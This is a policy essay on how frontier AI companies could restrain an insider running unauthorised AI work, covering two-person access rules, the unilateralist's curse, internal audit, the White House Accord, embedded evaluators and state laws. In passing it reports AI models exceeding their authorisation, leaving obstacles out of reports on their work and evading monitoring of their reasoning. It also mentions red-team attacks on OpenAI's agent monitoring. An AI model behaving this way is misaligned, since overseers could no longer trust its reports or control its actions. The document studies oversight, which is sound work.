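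There is little evidence that biosafety committees refuse projects. They usually ask for changes before they vote, so a low number of refusals does not prove that they approve everything. But when the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked committees across the United States for their minutes in 2004, many could not show that they had seriously reviewed anything. NIH did not require committees to publish their minutes until June 2025.

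The federal government's review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which began in 2017, covered only a handful of projects in its first five years. It approved two studies of bird flu.

Refusals by funders and public authorities are better documented. The US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS from 2014 to 2017, and NIH suspended dozens of studies in 2025. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, obtained a temporary halt to riskier genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT. It then made federal safety rules binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. None of these bodies expected to share in a laboratory's success, whereas a frontier AI company funds its own research, and the people who review that research may own shares in the company.

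### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve such tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed Kokotajlo's account and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

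OpenAI's own board learned of the test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee stopped an independent board member in a corridor after a six-hour meeting and mentioned it. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had brought it up in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the board that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

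The safety board could not prevent the test, because Microsoft could run the model without first getting its approval. The board approved the test afterwards, when it had little reason to refuse. The test had already happened, and a refusal would have meant admitting that the companies had broken their own rule. The approval may still have been reasonable, since the test was small and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone.

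The case differs somewhat from the R&D director's because it involved two companies and a product for the public. An internal experiment would be easier to start without approval and harder for a board member to hear about. If it went well, the director could ask for permission afterward and cite the results.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, so it had good commercial reasons to release the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

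This is evidence that a company will refuse to release a model because of how it behaves. The motive may have been partly commercial, since customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision, or whether the chief executive would have made it anyway. The case is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work if the group's advice changed the outcome than if the company's leaders already disliked the model.

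The successor had some of the same problems. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been an improvement on the model OpenAI withheld. The company had also strengthened its safeguards, but the two-month delay did not completely remove the problem.

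OpenAI's decision did not by itself stop staff from using GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that does things it isn't authorised to do may be more dangerous inside the company, where it could have access to source code and training systems, than when a customer uses it in a spreadsheet.

### A named person who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies who inside them can stop a system, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would name a person with authority over the decision and the date the arrangement began, rather than only describe a committee or a process. It would also include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They would expect a company that has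 never stopped anything to disclose that.

Under this proposal, the decision owner would record, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see the owner's name and a summary, but only an independent supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object safely. The record would cover decisions made well before release, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Someone at Microsoft would have had to sign for going ahead with GPT-4 in India without approval.

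The supervisor would be an independent team inside the company, led by someone who does not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving it the power to stop the company from starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models, or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. They admit that making this power binding would take a contract and eventually a law, whereas a company could publish names and records on its own immediately.

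They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for which checks must finish before the next step. OpenAI took about two months to understand the significance of what its engineers had noticed in May 2026. In that time, a director could finish more than a fifth of a nine-month project.

OpenAI could already meet part of this standard. It has stopped training for safety reasons, most recently for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from having a person with the information, independence and time to give the order. The 35-second cutoff would be little use if it took two months for anyone to realise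 it was needed.

The main objection to naming one person is that the company and the public will blame that person for everything, although a disaster usually has many causes. An executive may also be glad to let a subordinate sign. The named person may refuse anything risky, even if it is very useful. If the director's $200m project had a one in 10,000 chance of causing the $100bn accident instead of one in 100, the expected gain to society would be $290m. But a named person who would lose their career after an accident and gain nothing from success would still do better to refuse.

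Heart surgeons reacted in this way after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing their patients' death rates in the 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons and hospitals shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, and that the sickest patients fared worse as a result.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and use the example of a surgeon who refuses the sick. They propose judging the decision instead of the outcome. After a serious accident, a public review would examine whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and replied to warnings in writing. An owner who had done all three would have a defence despite the accident. They write that naming an owner is meant to keep responsibility for decisions from being lost in a committee, not to make one person answer for a whole institution's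 failure.

That would help, though reviewers who know that 50 people have died may struggle to judge the decision as if they didn't know. The owner might also write a careful record mainly for self-protection, as a board can when it receives an auditor's warning. Some excess caution may be worth accepting for the few projects that could cause a catastrophe, but not for every small experiment in a research department. The company would have to decide which projects need such an owner, perhaps with the director's help.

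The R&D director is the natural person to name on the record as a research project's owner. The prospect of blame might deter a director who knew the project was reckless, but not one who sincerely believed the system was safe.

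## Access rules that require more than one person

An access rule that requires someone else's approval to run a system can restrain even an R&D director who sincerely believes the system is safe.

A company can forbid people to use model weights on their own and punish anyone who does. It can also set up its computers to keep the weights locked until a second person approves. A director can break a rule and get approval afterwards, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India. If Microsoft and OpenAI had locked the model until their joint safety board agreed, Microsoft would have had to wait.

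A lock still depends on rules, because people choose the approvers and maintain the software. Changes to the lock therefore also need a second person's approval.

Model weights are the obvious thing to protect. Production code, the software that runs a model for customers or staff, also needs protection because a change to it can give the model new permissions. The model's standing instructions need it too, since an employee can rewrite them in minutes without a training run. A company can also require a second approval before anyone uses a large block of compute, so that the rules would cover training runs as well as finished models.

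Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended requiring more than one person to grant access to any system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access. An employee who needed to use a system would give a coworker a business reason and receive access for a limited time.

### Missile crews and pilots

The US Air Force uses rules and locks to stop one person from misusing a nuclear weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that to launch a missile, a crew must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn in time. US Air Force doctrine describes devices that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code.

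The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out rules for people who work near nuclear weapons. Commanders mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Anyone who is alone there with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon is in violation, even if they touch nothing.

Each of the two people must also have passed a reliability programme and completed the training, and must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong act promptly. Anyone who sees such an act must act immediately to stop it. Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair, and the guards who control entry to a zone can't pair with the people inside. A Department of Defense directive also excludes people with access to one category of sensitive weapon data from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

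Airlines tried a looser version of the two-person rule. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant came in when one pilot left. German airlines had dropped the requirement by 2017. A flight attendant could open the door for the captain, but might not notice a pilot entering the wrong altitude.

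Nuclear crews can recognise a wrong act because they have a written procedure to compare it with. An AI researcher who asks for access to a model often wants to try something new, so the second person has no such procedure to check the request against.

The Air Force's rules also restrain only the people who handle the weapons. Under Department of Defense policy, only the president can decide to use them. Missile officers check whether a launch order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

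A coworker who approves the R&D director's request may be responsible only for confirming that the director really sent it and that the business reason is plausible, and may not consider what the system could do. To restrain dangerous research, the company has to ask the coworker whether the work is safe and accept a refusal.

### The argument among biologists

In 2008 the FBI accused Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, of sending the letters that killed five people in 2001. Investigators pointed to the time he spent alone in the laboratory at night before the attacks. Ivins died before trial, but the case made people ask whether a scientist should ever be alone with a dangerous pathogen.

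In *Oversight Without Obstruction*, Richard Ebright, a laboratory director at Rutgers University, called for two people to be present whenever anyone in a high-containment laboratory handled a virus. He also wanted full video surveillance and psychological tests for staff.

Scientists in BSL-4 laboratories, which have the strictest containment and study viruses such as Ebola, mostly objected to a two-person rule. A second scientist in the room could also catch the disease, and a laboratory that needs two people for every task gets less done. *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues, 2009) reports that the directors of American BSL-4 laboratories concluded that video monitoring would sometimes work better than a colleague's presence. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* describes European and American scientists as strongly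 opposed to requiring the same minimum number of people for every procedure.

*Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* reports a safety record of more than 30 years without a clinical infection or an escape that made people nearby ill. That record is mainly about accidents, and it provides little evidence about the risk of a scientist deliberately taking something out of the lab.

The US government's biosecurity advisers, the NSABB, mostly sided with the laboratories. Their *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* recommended neither the two-person rule nor video monitoring for broad use, and advised institutions to consider them only after assessing the risks and effects. Neither side had much evidence. *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness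 of the programmes set up since 2001 to check whether laboratory staff were reliable.

Most of these drawbacks are smaller at an AI company. The second person can approve a request from another building, with no risk of infection. If 500 researchers each made one request a week and each request took ten minutes to check, the company would need just over two full-time reviewers. The greater danger is that reviewers who see hundreds of routine requests will stop reading them. A company would do better to require a second approval only for a few important actions and give the reviewer an hour for each.

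### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 senior people at a company can each deploy a system alone, and the system would do more harm than good. Each of them studies it honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them deploys it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. The average estimate may be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be too high. If a project's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, four people are enough for a roughly 50% chance that someone goes ahead.

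Auctions have the same problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, a landowner called Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. A well-meaning R&D director can make the same kind of mistake, so a company can't prevent it just by hiring people of good character.

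Discussion helps if people disagree because they know different things. If they still disagree after sharing what they know, each could allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimate is above 0, but if four people could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1. People rarely have numbers this precise, though, and an enthusiastic director may not believe that their own estimate is too high.

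A group can also lift the curse by agreeing on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a rule that only the tallest person may act would work, cutting the chance of a wrong deployment in the example from 64% to 5%. A company would get the same result by giving the R&D director sole authority, but the decision would then depend on the judgement of one person who wants the project. Bostrom and colleagues prefer a majority vote because it reduces the effect of one person's bias or error.

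The problem also occurs in reverse. If any of 20 people could veto a good project, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the company would lose 64% of its good projects. A company can reduce this loss by requiring two people to start something dangerous but letting one person stop it temporarily. A mistaken stop then causes a delay, which others can end after looking into it. The Air Force makes a comparable exception to its two-person rule for emergencies that immediately threaten people or a weapon.

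Some people doubt that unilateral action is a problem. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they call Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers a difficult case for their view. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this history as a reason to reject their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember.

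A company doesn't have to settle that argument before it restricts access to its model weights. An access rule prevents one person acting alone from running a system, while still letting anyone argue for the system and employees report a danger.

### Why two people may count as one

Now suppose the company requires two approvals, and each approver has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous project. If they judge independently, both get it wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that both simply do what the director wants. The chance of failure becomes

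0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, or about 6%.

The table extends this to other numbers of approvers. It also shows how often the company would lose a good project if each approver had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing one.

| Approvals required | Dangerous project passes, independent approvers | Dangerous project passes, 5% chance that all obey | Good project refused, independent approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
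| One | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Two out of two | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| Three out of three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |

The second approver's independence matters more than the number of approvers. Adding a third compulsory approver cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 5.1%, and even a hundred more could not bring it below 5%. With only two approvers, halving the chance that they obey cuts the chance of failure to 3.5%.

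Five per cent is probably too low for two of the R&D director's own employees, since the director may have hired them and may decide their next promotion. Even if they aren't afraid of the director, they might approve the request because a junior researcher can reasonably assume that the head of research knows more about the risks.

People who are independent of the director may know less about the work, since most of the experts are in the director's department. But the company can accept less expertise in return for independence. Suppose it pairs an expert who wrongly accepts 10% of dangerous projects with someone from outside the department who wrongly accepts 40%. If they judge independently, a dangerous project passes 4% of the time, which is less often than with two experts who have a 5% chance of both obeying the director.

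These figures assume that the two people don't make the same mistakes, as they might if both relied on the same test report. The company should also assign the approvers itself. If any of 20 colleagues could sign, the most optimistic one would effectively decide, and the unilateralist's curse would apply again.

### Who changed Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble with the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, twice in early 2025. In February, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to a May article in The Decoder, xAI said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking.

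On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again reported an unauthorised change and reversed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". So xAI already required a review of such changes, but an employee still made one without it.

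xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to ensure that employees could not change the instructions without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, IT-Online reported. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

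Outsiders have only xAI's word that either change was unauthorised. A company has reason to blame an embarrassing instruction on one employee, particularly an instruction that protects its owner from criticism. But if xAI's account is true, one person could change what a widely used chatbot told the public, and the company had not fixed this three months after the first change.

xAI did publish the instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the chatbot's code, and this time it did not blame a rogue employee. A second approval would not have prevented the episode if the approver had seen the same update and thought it harmless.

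A group of senators then asked xAI, in the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), what checks it had actually introduced after the May incident. The company had promised that employees would be unable to change the instructions without review, but had not publicly explained how it would ensure this.

Grok's users noticed the May change within hours because the chatbot was posting in public. If an R&D director changed the instructions of a system that only ten colleagues used, those ten might be the only people who could notice, and they might prefer the new version.

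### Access to weights and research jobs

Anthropic described its protections for model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security software, and Claude helps check routine changes. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so it has more time to notice someone copying a large model.

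Anthropic did not claim that the security standard containing these measures would stop someone like the R&D director. It promised strong protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. The standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who can request temporary access. An R&D director almost certainly can, but would still need a second person's approval. Anthropic said at the time that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. It has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard, so the 2025 definitions may not describe its present commitments.

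In June 2024, OpenAI said it required more than one person to approve access to research storage that contained model weights, and that the permission expired after a set period. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company, but it does not require more than one person to approve access.

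These commitments mostly aim to stop theft. The director doesn't need to take the weights out of the company, because the company's own machines can run the model. To restrain people from deploying a model unilaterally, the company also has to control what they do with it after they have legitimate access.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses AI agents and lets the company stop any such job centrally. The approver is the second person, so the approval requirement can restrain a company's R&D director only if someone else approves the safety cases.

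## Internal audit, outside evaluators and the law

An approval rule like OpenAI's can restrain the director only if people follow it. Approvers may stop reading the requests, and the director may find a way to run a job without approval. The board is unlikely to hear about either unless it has someone whose job is to check.

Banks and many other large companies divide the work of managing risk among three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who run the business. They are responsible for the risks it creates and operate the everyday controls. The second line consists of specialists in risk, security or legal compliance, who set rules for the managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both and report to the board.

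The R&D director is in the first line and responsible for the dangers of the department's research. A body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in the second line. An internal auditor would ask whether the director had sent the group every project that the rules cover, and whether the group's objections had ever changed anything.

All three lines of defence can still fail together. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the three-lines system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. An R&D director who has produced the company's best models would have the same advantage over an auditor.

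### An audit of the director's programme

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an audit would run, from planning to follow-up. The auditors would first read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework to learn its goals and how much risk it accepts. They would then list its risks and score each for likelihood and impact.

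The paper's sample list of risks includes "Internal misuse of unreleased model for unauthorized purposes", which describes the director's plan well. It scores 8, the lowest of the five, while theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15. The sample audit plan allots 280 days to three other subjects and none to internal misuse. These figures are only illustrations, but a real company could easily rank its risks in the same order, because it knows and trusts its own senior staff.

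If the board asks for an audit of internal misuse, the auditors trace how the harm could happen and mark each point where the company could prevent it. The R&D director needs compute for training, access to the model weights, connections to other systems and permission for internal use, so the auditors can examine the controls on all four. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, puts the most important controls into a plan with dates and staff. The board approves the plan, and the R&D director has no vote on it.

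During the audit itself, the auditors ask whether each control would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it. Suppose the company ran 2,000 research jobs in the past six months that needed an approved safety case, and five of them belonged to the director's programme and had no approval. If the auditors check 60 jobs at random, each of the five has a 3% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is about

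1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%.

Software that compared all 2,000 jobs with the list of approvals would find all five, unless the director had mislabelled them or split them into jobs too small to need approval. Gomez and colleagues call such automated checks continuous auditing and consider them the least mature option, partly because someone then has to audit the software.

The auditors would report that five jobs ran without approval, rate how serious this was and recommend a remedy, such as making the machines reject unapproved jobs. Management would reply, and the report would name a person to carry out the remedy by a certain date. The auditors would later ask for evidence that the remedy works.

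Internal auditors can't cancel the programme or take away the director's access. If the R&D department runs the machines, the person named to fix the problem may be the director, and the board would have to insist on somebody else. But their report, like any written warning, would make it legally riskier for the board to do nothing.

The audit also has to happen at the right time. Gomez and colleagues note that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. If the director's nine-month project starts at a random point in a one-year cycle, the audit has a 75% chance of beginning while the project is running. In a three-year cycle, the chance is 25%. A special review takes six to eight weeks and can start at any time, but someone must first suspect a problem.

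The paper acknowledges that internal audit has limits. Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but each extra person with access to weights or security logs could leak them. Without logs and interviews, auditors can confirm only that a control looks sensible as written. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not fixed a weakness it knew about.

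Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. If a company recruits auditors from its research department, they may have to check controls they helped design or question the director who used to promote them. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. They rely mainly on evidence from other industries, because in 2025 there was little sign that anyone was checking frontier AI companies' governance as a whole.

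### What twelve companies promised in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the public commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

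The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Any of the twelve could have scored 54% by copying the best commitment among them on each criterion.

Risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had the widest gap. The median was 20%, but the best existing commitments would add up to 75%. The scores were especially low for the people and bodies that might restrain an R&D director:

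| Safeguard in the framework | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Management committee for risk | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Central team coordinating risk management | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, though ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. The frameworks therefore describe the first line of defence fairly well, but often leave out the second and third. Even Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to place among these lines, because the officer approved decisions about training and deployment and so was poorly positioned to challenge them.

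These scores measure what companies published, not what they did. A company may have excellent internal auditors and not mention them, or it may make a promise and break it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on the model, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it would work. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that came third.

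Some of the frameworks have changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own that summer. In the assessment, all twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic has since made such a promise to one evaluator, though in a blog post. The largest change on internal checking came from a document the White House released in September.

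### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. They agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

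1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

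The second layer could become an internal audit unit like the one Gomez and colleagues propose, especially since its reports go to the board. But the accord calls for only the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent, so a company could put its internal team under the R&D director.

The first layer is mainly about what models do by themselves. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Controls designed to catch disobedience might not detect an obedient model doing something dangerous on a director's orders. Controls on dangerous capabilities would be more useful, because they could reveal what the system was able to do if somebody applied them to it.

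No part of the accord is enforceable. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't specify how to test a model or appoint a common auditor. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

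The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which would make lenient auditing harder. Crowell & Moring notes that these meetings carry a legal risk, because private plaintiffs have sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

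A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, long before the auditor has found anything. If the director had started a nine-month project on the day of the signing, the project would be four months in when the board committees were due to meet. At least OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders were testing AI models long before the accord, but usually briefly and on the company's terms. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. An evaluator in this position may learn a lot about a model without learning who in the company is using it, or for what.

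The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Sam Altman promised in September 2026 would work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

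METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is more independent. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

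Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Banks can't ask their examiners to leave, but Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

METR could plausibly come across the director's programme at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues, so an engineer worried about the project could tell them. However, details of model architecture are off limits, and the team's six members can't follow every experiment in a large research department.

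There is some evidence that METR would report bad news. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the accord.

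Each organisation has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will have six people in the company for four months, the longest fixed term, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

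OpenAI's restrictions on its outside evaluators would make it harder for an engineer on the director's project to tell them about dangerous research. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

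Even if the engineer reached Apollo, Apollo could not publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees might now hesitate to talk to an evaluator. All three thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise.

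OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets from outside assessors, and these assessors can announce when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, the check most likely to expose an R&D director who had skipped a review.

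An evaluator who studies models can also miss a project because nobody mentions it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. If an R&D director at one of these companies had been running a better model without its leaders' knowledge, METR would not have been given access to it. To find it, METR would have needed records of who was using the company's computers.

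Outsiders have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A director could exploit similar weaknesses to hide an agent's activity, so fixing them would make secret work harder even if nobody suspected the director.

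### What the law would reveal

Companies can withdraw from the accord or end an evaluator's visit, but they can't opt out of a statute. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models.

| | In force | Who could learn of the programme | When |
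|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State emergency services office | Normally within three months of an internal risk assessment, or 15 days of discovering a serious incident |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | The company's board, then the EU's AI Office | When internal checks find it; for the AI Office, usually by market release |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A state office for AI oversight | Within 72 hours of establishing that a serious incident has happened |
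| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An outside auditor | At the first audit that covers it |

SB 53 deals most directly with internal use. It applies in full to companies that have more than $500m in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

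A nine-month project would span about three of these summaries, but they cover only the assessments the company has made. If the director never submitted the system for assessment, a summary could omit it without containing a false statement. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so employees and shareholders would not learn about the project from them.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A system that quietly obeyed the director would not trigger a report until it had done serious harm. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, which is 0.5% of the cost of the director's $200m project. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

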